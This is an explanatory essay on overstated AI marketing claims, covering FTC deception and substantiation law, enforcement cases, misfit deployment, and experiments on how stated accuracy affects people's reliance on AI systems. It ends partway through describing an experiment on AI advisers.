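# Overstated claims in AI marketing and unsafe deployment

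## What counts as a false claim about an AI product

Companies claim that their artificial intelligence (AI) systems can detect disease, draft contracts, find weapons and tell human writing from machine writing. Overclaiming means stating or implying that a system can do more, or works more reliably, than the evidence shows. Lawyers and regulators often use the term AI washing for overstatements about whether a product uses AI, how much it does so, or what its AI can do. Some of these products are then used in schools, hospitals and cars, where they do not perform well enough. People disagree about how far the claims cause the unsafe use, and about whether stricter rules on claims would prevent it. Both questions depend on what makes a claim false. In the United States, the answer comes mostly from advertising law that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency,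 developed decades ago for mouthwash, aerials and cars.

### One sales line, taken apart

Suppose the maker of a phone app that checks photographs of moles advertises it like this: "The genius in your pocket. Our AI reasons like a dermatologist and spots skin cancer with 95% accuracy, so you can stop worrying."

The 95% figure is an express claim, meaning that the seller states it outright, and a test could show it to be wrong. An implied claim is a factual message that the seller never states but that buyers reasonably take from a name, image, demonstration or turn of phrase. "So you can stop worrying" is an example, because plenty of buyers would reasonably take it to mean that a clear result makes a visit to the doctor unnecessary. "The genius in your pocket" looks like puffery, which is praise too vague for anyone to test and which the law does not treat as a factual claim. "Reasons like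 a dermatologist" is harder to classify because it sounds like puffery, but one could test it by giving the app and a group of dermatologists the same cases and comparing the answers.

The FTC's Policy Statement on Deception (1983) explains how the agency sorts such language. The agency can often identify an implied claim from the advertisement alone, by looking at the whole text and at which phrases appear together. The label on Listerine mouthwash, for instance, put a claim about killing germs directly before a mention of colds and sore throats, and the Commission found that the pairing implied a promise to cure colds. When the meaning is less clear, the agency needs outside evidence, such as expert opinion, consumer testimony or a survey of how people understood the advertisement. The FTC generally allows puffery, meaning exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. But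 it rejected that defence from a company that had called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", because the phrase lent weight to the grossly exaggerated claims around it. By the same reasoning, "genius" may not count as puffery if the next sentence gives an accuracy figure.

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on AI companies that steer their systems' outputs toward undisclosed ideological aims. It argued that the steering may contradict what the companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, about how well the systems suit various tasks. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, objected that much of the marketing in question, such as "Like an expert in your pocket", is puffery. He argued that if the agency thinks consumers draw a specific factual promise from a slogan, it has to produce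 surveys or similar evidence for each company. That seems right for a slogan standing alone, but his objection is weaker when the slogan introduces a number or a demonstration. Sayyed accepts that a claim to replace a lawyer or match clinical baselines is specific enough for the ordinary test.

### The test for deception

The main statute on false claims about AI products is the FTC Act, whose Section 5 prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" (quoted in FTC, 2016). To prove deception, the FTC must establish all three of its elements.

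The FTC must show a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, but it does not have to find a customer whom the seller actually fooled. It looks at the advertisement as a whole, so a true sentence in the small print may not correct a false headline. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* gives a recent example from the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own review body, whose recommendations are voluntary. Apple had put an "Available Now" banner above AI features that it released in stages over the following six months, and the division concluded that footnotes did not adequately qualify the banner. Videos count as well. Google unlisted a video demonstration of its Gemini model after the division inquired about it. An omission misleads when the missing fact changes the meaning of the rest. If the maker of the mole app had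 tested it only on pale skin, failing to say so could be misleading.

A claim is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. A seller is not liable for every foolish reading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, an old example that the 1983 statement repeats. But misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, and if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would react. The line about moles might therefore mislead an anxious layperson but not a dermatologist.

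Finally, the claim must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do. The FTC presumes this for express claims and for claims that significantly involve health or safety, but is more cautious about some implied claims. Materiality also covers what people do with a product after buying it. For example, the FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. For AI products, the inclusion of later use may be the most important detail of the test, because a buyer who believes an inflated claim can lose more by relying on the system than by paying for it.

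A claim can be deceptive whatever the maker's motive, even if the maker sincerely believes the 95% figure. AI products are subject to the same laws as other products. Zweifel-Keegan reported in *A view from DC* that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told an audience in September 2026 that it was not the time for new laws and that the agency would enforce existing ones, including against companies whose autonomous AI agents cause harm.

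### Why a claim can be unlawful before anyone proves it false

Suppose the maker of the mole app never tested it and chose 95% because it sounded impressive. A university later runs a proper trial and gets 96%. The maker still broke the law when it published the advertisement, even though the claim was true, because it had no evidence for the claim at the time.

An objective claim implies that the seller has grounds for it. Consumers would rely less on a figure if they knew that nobody had measured it, so a seller without grounds has misled them even if the figure turns out to be correct. Substantiation is the evidence that an advertiser must hold for a factual claim before making it, and the FTC (1984) reaffirmed this requirement in a policy statement. If the claim is later proved true, the agency may decide not to sue or may seek a narrower order, but the seller is still liable.

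The amount of evidence a seller needs depends on the claim. A seller who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. Otherwise the FTC weighs six things: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and the amount that experts in the field consider reasonable. Someone can die if an app misses a melanoma, so its maker would need much more evidence than the maker of an app that recommends songs.

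The FTC used both theories in its case against DoNotPay, a subscription service that its owner promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a letter to a member of the public who had commented on the case, the FTC listed the claim that the service operated like a human lawyer as unsubstantiated. It listed two other claims as false or misleading, including the claim that the service could check a small business's website for breaches of federal and state law using only an email address. On the lawyer claim, the FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether its output reached a human lawyer's level and had not retained attorneys to check its quality. The agency did not need to show that the chatbot was worse than a lawyer. No court decided that question either, because DoNotPay agreed to a consent order, a binding settlement with an agency that usually contains no admission of wrongdoing.

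Such orders state the standard of proof that the seller must meet in future. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI weapon detection to schools, requires "competent and reliable evidence". By this it means tests, studies or other research that draw on what specialists in the field know. Qualified people must have done and evaluated the work objectively, using methods "generally accepted in the profession to yield accurate and reliable results". The evidence must also hold up against everything else known, so one good trial is not enough if three others went badly. The order also applies to implied claims, including those made through a product's name or a picture. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations.

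The definition contains no test method, sample size or pass mark. It leaves those to the profession, which works well only if the profession has settled on a test. The FTC went further for home insulation. It reasoned that buyers had no standard measure for comparing products, so it wrote a rule that prescribes one way of measuring performance and requires sellers to disclose the result. A claim standard is a rule like this one, which sets the evidence, definitions or limits that must accompany a claim about performance.

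### Business buyers and state law

Much AI is sold to schools, hospitals and firms, and the law protects these professional buyers too. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026), a review of recent enforcement, notes that many of the FTC's latest AI washing cases involve claims to other businesses, and that the same rules on substantiation and deception apply. A vendor that supplies misleading sales material to resellers can also be liable. The agency takes a buyer's expertise into account, so it judges an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know. But even an expert buyer, such as a hospital's purchasing office, cannot see a vendor's unpublished test results.

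Every state also has its own consumer protection law for advertisements that run there, according to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Texas used its law against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' charts for hospitals. According to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), the company had advertised that its software made up false statements, known as hallucinations, at a rate of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about safety. The settlement carried no fine, but for five years Pieces must either explain what any advertised metric means and how it calculated the number, or retain an independent auditor. It must also give customers documents on the product's intended purpose, known limits and foreseeable misuses.

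In its July 2026 proposal, the FTC argued that federal law overrides Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act wherever the two conflict. Sayyed replied that a company could obey both by following the state's requirements and disclosing that it does. This dispute is about laws that make companies alter what their systems produce, not ordinary state bans on deceptive advertising.

### Four kinds of claim

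In 2023 FTC staff gave marketers a short list of questions, reproduced in Fox Rothschild's *Another AI Post You Bet* (2023), which asks whether they are exaggerating what the product can do, whether they are promising that it beats a product without AI, whether they are aware of the risks, and whether the product uses AI at all. These are sensible questions for a marketing department, but asking what a claim is about helps more in working out what evidence it needs.

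Some companies claim only that their product uses AI. In principle, one can check this by examining the product, though the term "AI" is loose. Cooley's *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check* notes the FTC staff's view that a product does not contain AI merely because its developers used an AI tool to build it. According to Loeb & Loeb, Growth Cave promised "AI software" that would automate nearly all the work of running an online course, but users had to do most of it by hand.

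A company that advertises an accuracy figure needs a measurement to support it. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised its program for detecting AI-written text as over 98% accurate, but that it was 53% accurate in testing. Few cases are this clear, because a figure measured honestly on one set of examples can be badly wrong for another.

Claims to a general ability, such as reasoning or working at the level of a lawyer, are harder to assess. Testing a product on a thousand photographs of moles can support a claim about how it performs on such photographs, but "reasons like a dermatologist" also covers rashes, unusual medical histories and knowing when to refer a patient. The seller needs evidence for all of these or must narrow the claim. Claims of this kind are the closest to puffery, which gives sellers a reason to keep them vague.

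Claims that a product is safe to use can also be false. The FTC alleged that NGL Labs, which marketed an anonymous messaging app to children, falsely claimed that its automated filters kept harmful content out. An accuracy figure alone cannot establish that a product is safe, because safety also depends on who acts on the output, whether anyone checks it and how much harm a mistake does, all of which vary from buyer to buyer.

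### Misfit deployment

Misfit deployment is the use of a system in a setting, on a population or with a degree of trust that its tested performance does not support. Suppose the mole app really did score 95% in its test. Nurses took the test photographs in a well-lit clinic, nearly all the patients were pale-skinned adults, and a dermatologist reviewed every result. A man who photographs his own back in a dim bathroom is using the app in an untested setting, and a clinic that screens mostly dark-skinned patients is using it on a population the test barely covered. A woman who cancels her appointment after a clear result is trusting the app without the dermatologist's review that the test included, even if her skin and lighting match the test conditions.

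The app has not malfunctioned in any of these cases. An app malfunctions when it fails to perform as tested under the tested conditions, for example because a software update scrambles the colours in the pictures. Ordinary errors are not malfunctions, since an app with 95% accuracy gets one case in twenty wrong even when it works just as it did in the trial. Deliberate misuse is also different, because the user knows that the use is improper and wants the result anyway, as when an employee photographs somebody else's melanoma to get sick leave.

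People dispute where false claims end and misuse begins, because a maker can point to its product's intended use (the task, users and setting it says it built the product for) and call everything else misuse. But if the maker tells users to see a doctor in its terms of service and to stop worrying in its advertisement, a woman who cancels her doctor's appointment is doing what the maker encouraged in the advertisement.

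Advertising law has no term for misfit deployment, but the 1983 statement describes something close to it. The FTC reasoned that a seller who offers a product for sale implies that it is fit for the purposes for which it is offered, and that concealing its unfitness is a deceptive omission. That would probably cover the man in the bathroom, since the maker knows that people who buy a phone app use it at home. It would not cover a hospital that, on its own initiative, uses an honestly described app to decide which patients see a specialist. Those patients face a real risk although nobody has made a false claim. Conversely, an app with a wildly inflated accuracy figure may do no harm if a doctor checks every result.

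## Three views of how marketing claims relate to unsafe use

Suppose a clinic buys the mole app, stops sending clear results to a dermatologist, and misses a melanoma. One could blame the maker for advertising 95% accuracy without evidence, the clinic for dropping the check, or the shortage of dermatologists that made the clinic want an app. Writers on AI marketing tend to favor one of these answers, so they recommend different remedies: policing claims, leaving decisions to buyers and users, or controlling the products. Few hold any of these positions without qualification, and some support more than one.

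### False claims lead to unsafe use

On this view, a false claim causes harm by changing what the buyer does. The clinic believes the 95% figure and buys the app. Because it thinks the app is nearly as good as a specialist, it uses it in cases where no one has tested it, such as on children or rashes. Then it stops paying a dermatologist to check the results, and a patient with a melanoma gets a clear result and goes home. If the maker had advertised only what it could support, the clinic would have bought something else or kept the dermatologist. A regulator who stops the false claim therefore prevents the harm.

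The FTC's allegations against Evolv, which sells weapon scanners, follow much of this pattern. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) notes that Evolv advertised scanners that people could walk through without emptying their pockets, so that customers could screen with fewer staff than metal detectors need. The FTC alleged that false claims had induced customers to buy the scanner. It also alleged that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that its false alarm rate rose as high as 50% at more sensitive settings. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) supports the complaint because it protected both the schools that had bought the scanners and the children whose safety partly depends on them. Neither commissioner described a weapon getting into a school because staff had trusted an advertisement,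 so their statements show only a risk of that harm.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give a broader account of how AI products fail. They started with a public database of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which people reported harm from a failure of the technology, and sorted the failures into four groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
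|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No system could do the job, either in principle or with any data that exist | Software that claims to infer criminality from a face |
| Engineering failures | Developers design or build the system badly, or leave out safety features | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, whose makers had to throw out two-thirds of their records |
| Post-deployment failures | The system meets conditions, attacks or uses that its makers did not plan for | A search engine that answered a question about seizures with a list of things not to do |
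| Communication failures | Sellers or researchers overstate what the system can do, or sell it for a purpose it cannot reliably serve | ScaleFactor, which sold AI bookkeeping that, former employees said, human accountants mostly did by hand |

Overclaiming belongs to the last group, but Raji and colleagues observe that communication failures often occur with the others. This makes sense, because a company with a bad product still has to persuade somebody to buy it. Raji and colleagues argue that exaggerated claims create "unearned trust" and can lead to overreliance, which means acting on a wrong output that a check would have caught.

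Their most detailed example is Rekognition, the facial recognition service that Amazon sold to police. Rekognition reports a match when its confidence passes a threshold, which the customer can change. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the default threshold to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%. But its blog posts and other promotions had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise the threshold was in manuals that customers did not read or use. At least one police client said it had not known it needed to change the default. The ACLU's false matches came from a test, not from arrests, but the case shows how marketing can lead customers to use a product in a riskier way than its maker recommends.

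A buyer who could check the claims would break the chain early. Economists have long studied markets in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not, and they call these markets for lemons, after bad used cars. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, applied the idea to AI. In their model a good system is worth 27 coins to a buyer and a lemon 4.5. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart will pay at most the average value, so if λ is the share of lemons on the market, the highest price is

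(1 − λ) × 27 + λ × 4.5.

The price is 20.25 coins when three in ten systems are lemons and 13.5 coins when six in ten are. An honest company that needs 15 coins to cover the cost of building a good system can stay in business in the first case but not in the second. When it leaves, the share of lemons rises and the price falls again, which drives out more sellers of good systems.

This is why some regulators argue that overclaiming hurts honest companies as well as customers. When the FTC settled with Workado, Chris Mufarrige, director of its Bureau of Consumer Protection, complained that misleading claims about AI make it harder for legitimate providers to reach consumers. Ferguson told Congress in April 2026 that the agency encourages growth by pursuing those "who undermine innovation through deception", according to the law firm Troutman (2026). Honest sellers may also start to exaggerate.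 *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) lists "competitive pressure to exaggerate" among the effects on the industry. If one maker wins contracts by inventing a figure of 95%, a rival whose true figure is 88% has to inflate it or lose the business.

Erlei and colleagues tested how buyers behave, but not sellers. They asked 330 people to judge photographs of skin, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each of 30 decisions, participants could answer themselves or choose one of ten simulated AI systems to answer for them. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. People who saw only the systems' names chose lemons about as often as if they had picked at random, and they learned little over the 30 rounds. Other participants saw an accuracy score for each system and chose far fewer lemons, even though a third of the lemons also had high scores.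 When three or six of the ten systems were lemons, participants who saw scores got roughly one more answer in ten right. When nine were lemons, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

So ignorance did a lot of harm and even partial information helped, as this view predicts. But the scores were truthful and nobody advertised anything, so the experiment does not show what a false claim does. The lemons were also much worse than most real products. If a system gets yes-or-no questions right only 15% of the time, a user who always does the opposite of what it advises will be right 85% of the time.

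Researchers who worry about exaggeration have mostly not traced the full path from claim to harm. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, argue that the problem begins before any product exists, when machine-learning papers promise social benefits based on test scores alone. They leave the causal links between such promises and harm to future work. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) suggests that regulation may need to cover how companies describe AI as well as how it performs, but its experiment used a low-stakes motor task and did not test for harm.

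### Buyers and users decide

A person, not an advertisement, makes an arrest or takes their hands off the wheel, and that person usually has the product in front of them and the instructions within reach. People who stress this do not generally defend false advertising, but they think it explains less of the harm than regulators suppose and that attempts to stamp it out have drawbacks of their own.

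Vendors do publish warnings. Tesla answers criticism of the name Autopilot by pointing to its instructions that drivers must stay attentive, and school officials have defended weapon scanners as one layer of security among several. Amazon's manual for Rekognition included the recommended threshold, and on this view, a police force that may arrest people based on a match has good reason to read the manual.

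Other users may misuse a system even without misleading advertising. Raji and colleagues cite documents showing that the Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. More modest marketing probably would not have given the police better photographs. Raji and colleagues reply that designers can anticipate such misuse and build in warnings or error messages. That is a fair criticism of the product, but not of its marketing.

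Institutions can also try a product before they commit to it. New York's transit authority ran a pilot of facial recognition that reportedly had an error rate of 100%. Sellers also have reasons to be honest when they face good competitors. In a speech in September 2025, Mufarrige argued that competition motivates companies to provide truthful and useful information, and called robust competition "a form of consumer protection". This view is consistent with suing Workado, because a regulator can punish plain falsehoods and still rely mainly on the market to protect buyers.

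Ferguson made the legal case for holding users responsible in a dissent about a tool, not an advertisement. The FTC had obtained an order barring Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, from offering a tool that generates customer reviews, on the theory that people might use it to post fake ones. Ferguson warned that this approach "threatens to turn honest innovators into lawbreakers". DiResta (2026) recounts in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the agency set the order aside in December 2025 under a federal policy of not unduly burdening AI innovation, while it continued to pursue companies that misstate what their products can do. In practice, therefore, the disagreement is about conduct that doesn't involve a plainly false claim.

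Critics of the FTC worry that broad power over marketing claims will lead it to penalize honest companies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the agency's July 2026 proposal on steered outputs could expose a company that "merely makes a mistake" to liability. The International Center for Law & Economics warned that poorly designed rules can restrict truthful speech and so make it harder for consumers to inform themselves.

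The best evidence for this last worry comes from breakfast cereal advertising. Between 1978 and 1984, evidence grew that high-fibre diets are associated with lower rates of cancer, but American cereal buyers took no notice. In late 1984 Kellogg began advertising the connection for its All-Bran. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) threatened to seize the cereal as an unapproved drug, but backed down when the FTC and the National Cancer Institute defended the company. Other manufacturers then advertised the fibre in their own cereals. The USDA Economic Research Service reports that the average fibre content of cereal, weighted by market share, rose by 7% between 1985 and 1987, from 1.64 to 1.75 grams an ounce. An FTC study by Pauline Ippolito and Alan Mathios found that the advertisements reached groups that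 government health information had not.

If the FDA had carried out its threat, those groups might have kept eating cornflakes. However, the increase in fibre was small, and the National Cancer Institute backed Kellogg. The story is a good argument against suppressing claims that have support, but a much weaker one against asking sellers for evidence.

Playing down what AI can do also causes problems. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) complained that language technology researchers were describing current systems by the failures of old ones. BERT, a widely studied model from 2018, scored slightly worse than chance on a small test of common sense, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Yet in a sample of ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed such models, none examined a model released after the summer of 2019. Bowman thinks that critics who exaggerate weaknesses to discourage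 harmful uses will defeat their own purpose. An operator who sees a system working well every day has little reason to believe people who say it cannot understand language, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Bowman also grants that hype can encourage reckless deployment where the stakes are high.

Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, adds that critics tend to judge AI by its current limits and by examples chosen to make it fail, and so miss uses in which it would help. Sharoff mentions Microsoft's 2018 claim that its machine translation equalled that of human professionals. Other researchers soon found flaws in the test behind the claim, and Raji and colleagues list the claim as an overstated capability. Sharoff writes that it looked much more reasonable by 2025. Later progress would not have helped anyone who relied on the 2018 version, but it does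 mean that warnings about AI, like marketing claims, can become outdated.

Underuse also appeared in the lemons experiment. Thirty participants could see for certain which of their ten systems was good, and that system was right 90% of the time. They still gave it only 57.7% of their decisions, and lost about five correct answers in thirty as a result. If people already hold back from good systems, more warnings could make underuse worse. Mufarrige (2026) similarly argues that disclosing more information does not always improve outcomes, and gives the example that the details of internal combustion would only confuse most car buyers.

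### Honest advertising would not be enough

New York's transit authority went ahead with facial recognition after the pilot, when it already had its own figures and marketing could not have misled it about them. On the third view, this is to be expected because many institutions want automation so badly that the truth about a product hardly affects their decision.

Hendrix (2024) interviewed the best-known proponents of this argument, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI Snake Oil*, which shares its title with their book. "Broken AI is appealing to broken institutions", Narayanan told him. A company that gets hundreds or thousands of applications for each job has a broken hiring process, and its human resources department needs a way to narrow them down. Narayanan thinks many hiring tools are just "elaborate random number generators". But a random number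 generator can also reduce a thousand applicants to ten, and calling it AI gives the department an excuse for its choice.

Vendors do make promises to such customers. In a promotional video that WBUR (2024) played, HireVue's chief executive described its AI-assisted video interviews as "consistent, fair, and based on objective criteria". If Narayanan is right, a promise like this does more to help a company justify the purchase afterwards than to persuade it to buy. Murray's *How to spot real value in AI* reports a talk in which Narayanan described software that scores candidates' personalities from 30-second videos. The article does not name the vendor. The scores changed radically when experimenters added a bookshelf to the background or removed a pair of glasses. An employer could run the same test in an afternoon, but it has no reason to if it mainly wants a shorter list of candidates.

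Some of the cases that Raji and colleagues collected fit this account better than one based on deception. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams that international students had taken in Britain. It classed 58% of more than 58,000 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, began cancelling visas even though it lacked the expertise to validate these results and had not yet obtained an expert opinion. Anyone who wanted to know whether the method worked would have doubted a result that cast suspicion on 97% of the tests. In Indiana, a governor who had signed a $1.4 billion contract with a group of technology companies persisted with automated welfare decisions even though denials of applications rose by 54%.

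Other institutions understand the technology well. Kapoor told Hendrix that the big social media companies, which build some of the most advanced AI, are not victims of its false promise and make deliberate business decisions about where to use it. A product can also do harm because it works. Narayanan's example in the talk is mass surveillance by facial recognition, which he considers dangerous partly because it has become so accurate. He also criticised the algorithms that help judges decide whom to detain before trial, and put their accuracy below 70% at best. Even if a vendor disclosed that figure prominently, a court with too many defendants and too little time might still buy the software.

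In these remarks, Narayanan and Kapoor explain a pattern but do not estimate how many institutions would knowingly buy a useless tool. They also do not dismiss the effect of hype. They wrote a book to help people tell AI that works from AI that doesn't, which suggests they think false promises make a difference.

Truthful advertising may also not be enough to prevent harm because the person a system harms is often not the customer. An automated screening tool wrongly reported to a landlord that Davone Jackson had an arrest record. Jackson lost a chance at low-income housing and lived in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter for nearly a year. Better information for landlords might have helped him indirectly, but he was not the tool's customer, so he could not reconsider the purchase or cancel the contract.

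Several legal tools apply even when nobody has lied. In comments it describes in EPIC (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, supported the FTC's order against Workado but urged the agency to treat such practices as unfair as well as deceptive. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits, so the FTC can use this power against a harmful product regardless of how it is advertised.

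Product liability law applies more directly to people like Jackson, since an injured person can sue the maker of a defective product without having bought or used it. But Raji and colleagues found in 2022 that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict in the United States. Courts had not settled whether software counts as a product, and since no amount of testing can guarantee code without bugs, it is hard to say how much testing a careful company should do. They argue that the systems in their taxonomy fail at basic tasks, not in rare, unforeseeable situations, and that a court should have no trouble calling them defective. Warranty law is easier to use, but it gets the buyer roughly the value of the sale and does little for anyone else.

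The most demanding remedy is to make vendors prove that a product works before they may sell it. American medicine eventually took this route. Clark Stanley, the original snake oil salesman, was only fined in 1917 after federal investigators found that his liniment contained mineral oil, red pepper and turpentine but no snake oil. The law at the time dealt mainly with false labels. Congress did not require makers to show that drugs were safe before sale until 1938, or effective until 1962. Raji and colleagues see signs of a similar approach to AI in the FDA's guidance on medical software and the European Union's draft AI Act. Both stressed performance, and the draft act required checks before high-risk systems reached the market. Raji and colleagues conclude that products that do not function "should not have the opportunity to affect people's lives", and they suggest that buyers also write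 performance requirements into their purchasing rules.

These controls also leave gaps. A regulator approves a product for an intended use, but a hospital can still use it for something else. Institutions set their own purchasing tests, and one that is desperate for automation may set an easy test.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts that research could establish. One is whether claims change how much people rely on a system once they have it. If nurses check the mole app's results as carefully after reading "95%" as after reading "80%", false claims may cost clinics money without making patients less safe. In the lemons experiment, accuracy scores changed which systems people chose but had no clear effect on how often they handed over a decision. But the participants made a new choice each time, and a nurse who has used the same app for a year may behave differently.

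Another question is whether buyers can find out that a claim is false, and how soon. A buyer with the staff and money to run a good test can protect itself from a dishonest vendor. MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, cancelled its contracts for IBM's Watson, but only after the project had cost $62 million. The Home Office lacked the expertise to check. If buyers check and go ahead anyway, as the transit authority did, then both trusting buyers to protect themselves and focusing on false claims look misplaced.

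People also disagree about whether marketing claims caused the failures already on record. The 283 cases cannot settle this, because Raji and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the technology itself and deliberately set aside failures in its surroundings, which are the ones Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. Raji and colleagues also do not say how many cases fall into each group in the taxonomy. Finding an inflated claim alongside an injury would not show that the claim caused it, because the buyer might have done the same thing without the claim.

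Finally, how users respond to a corrected claim helps show how much the claim contributed to unsafe use. Suppose 100 clinics have bought the mole app and stopped using a dermatologist, and a regulator then makes the company replace its invented 95% with a measured 80%. If 70 clinics cancel, an honest advertisement would probably have prevented most of the unsafe use. If 70 carry on because they cannot find a dermatologist, it would have prevented little. The clinics might also keep the app and bring the dermatologist back to check its results. The correction would then have made patients safer, and the company would have kept its customers.

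## Do claims change how much people rely on a system?

A nurse who reads that a mole-checking app is 95% accurate may expect more of it, say she trusts it more, or check its results less often. The danger to patients comes mainly from less checking. Experiments have measured expectations, stated trust and behaviour, and a claim that changes one does not always change the others.

### An ordinary mouse with imaginary AI

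In May 2026, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* reported an experiment in which 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. The mouse worked the same way throughout, but each student used it under three descriptions, in random order. In one, it was described as a standard mouse. In another, a pop-up message said that machine learning would correct jerky movements and speed up long ones. In the third, students rested their left hand on a fake sensor that supposedly read their heart rate and sweat so that AI could adjust the cursor.

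Before each round, the students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other versions, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The average was 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each of the supposed AI versions. The experimenters then measured performance with Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing, which gives the difficulty of a movement in bits as

log₂(2D / W),

where D is the distance to the target and W is the target's width. Dividing the difficulty (adjusted for how widely the clicks scatter) by the time taken gives a score that rewards both speed and accuracy. The students averaged 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the others, and error rates stayed between 8% and 9%. Their ratings of workload and ease of use after each round did not differ significantly either. Yet in interviews most of them reported noticing the AI's help, and nobody suspected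 a trick.

The experiment had 28 participants, so it could have missed a small effect. A bigger limitation is that a mouse gives no advice, so the students had nothing to check or overrule. The result shows that a label can create a false expectation, which could matter to someone deciding what to buy, but it does not show that a label makes anyone careless.

Earlier work cited in the paper has similar findings. Leffrang and Mueller found that calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed its advice. Langer and colleagues found that people thought a system called "AI" was more competent than one called a "computer", though in some uses they also thought it was less fair and trusted it less. Surveys asking drivers what they think a car can do if it has a feature called Autopilot also measure expectations rather than driving behavior.

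### Telling people an accuracy figure

Stating a system's accuracy as a number seems to affect behaviour more than a label alone does. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three large experiments run before chatbots became common. In the first, 1,994 online workers guessed whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. After each guess, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some had read that the model was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large earlier set of daters, while others got no figure. All of them saw the same predictions.

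The main measure was how often participants switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Those who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched more often than those who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. Over the first twenty cases, the stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching between participants, a modest share because people differ a lot in how readily they take advice. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

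Halfway through, each participant saw their own score and the model's score, which was 80% for everyone. After that, the stated figure explained only 1.4% of the variation in switching, and its share of the variation in how much people said they trusted the model fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. Most of the claim's effect disappeared once people had seen the model perform, but some of it remained.

How much a stated accuracy figure still matters once people have seen the system perform seems to depend on how well it does and how large the exaggeration was. In Yin and colleagues' second experiment, with 757 people, some participants read that the model was 60% accurate and others read 90%. When the model got only 55% of the first twenty cases right, the difference between the two groups was no longer detectable, but when it got all twenty right, the difference persisted. The third experiment, with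 1,042 people, compared stated figures of 50% and 90%, and this wider gap still affected behaviour after participants had watched the model score 55%. An exploratory analysis suggested that people trusted the model more if it had beaten their own score, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. If that is right, a vendor who exaggerates wildly may lose trust that an honest one would have kept, but only among users who can see the results.

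All of these figures were true, because the experimenters had built four models that reached those accuracies on the earlier data. The participants were therefore like a clinic whose app scored 95% in an honestly run trial but does worse on the clinic's own patients. An invented figure would probably have had the same effect at first, because participants had no way to tell the difference.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that also found that people rely more on systems they are told are more accurate or see perform better. But people don't always follow a system with a good score. In a small experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants read that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37.0% of the answers right by themselves and 49.8% after seeing the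 AI's answers, though they could probably have come close to 76% by copying every one. An overstated accuracy figure could therefore improve decisions when people would otherwise rely too little on a good system, but it is most dangerous when the system is worse than the person using it.

### What people assume when they get no figure

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested what happens when the seller makes no claim about accuracy. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and tried to pick the real one. They then saw an AI adviser's choice and could switch to it. Different groups had advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Only some participants learned their adviser's accuracy.

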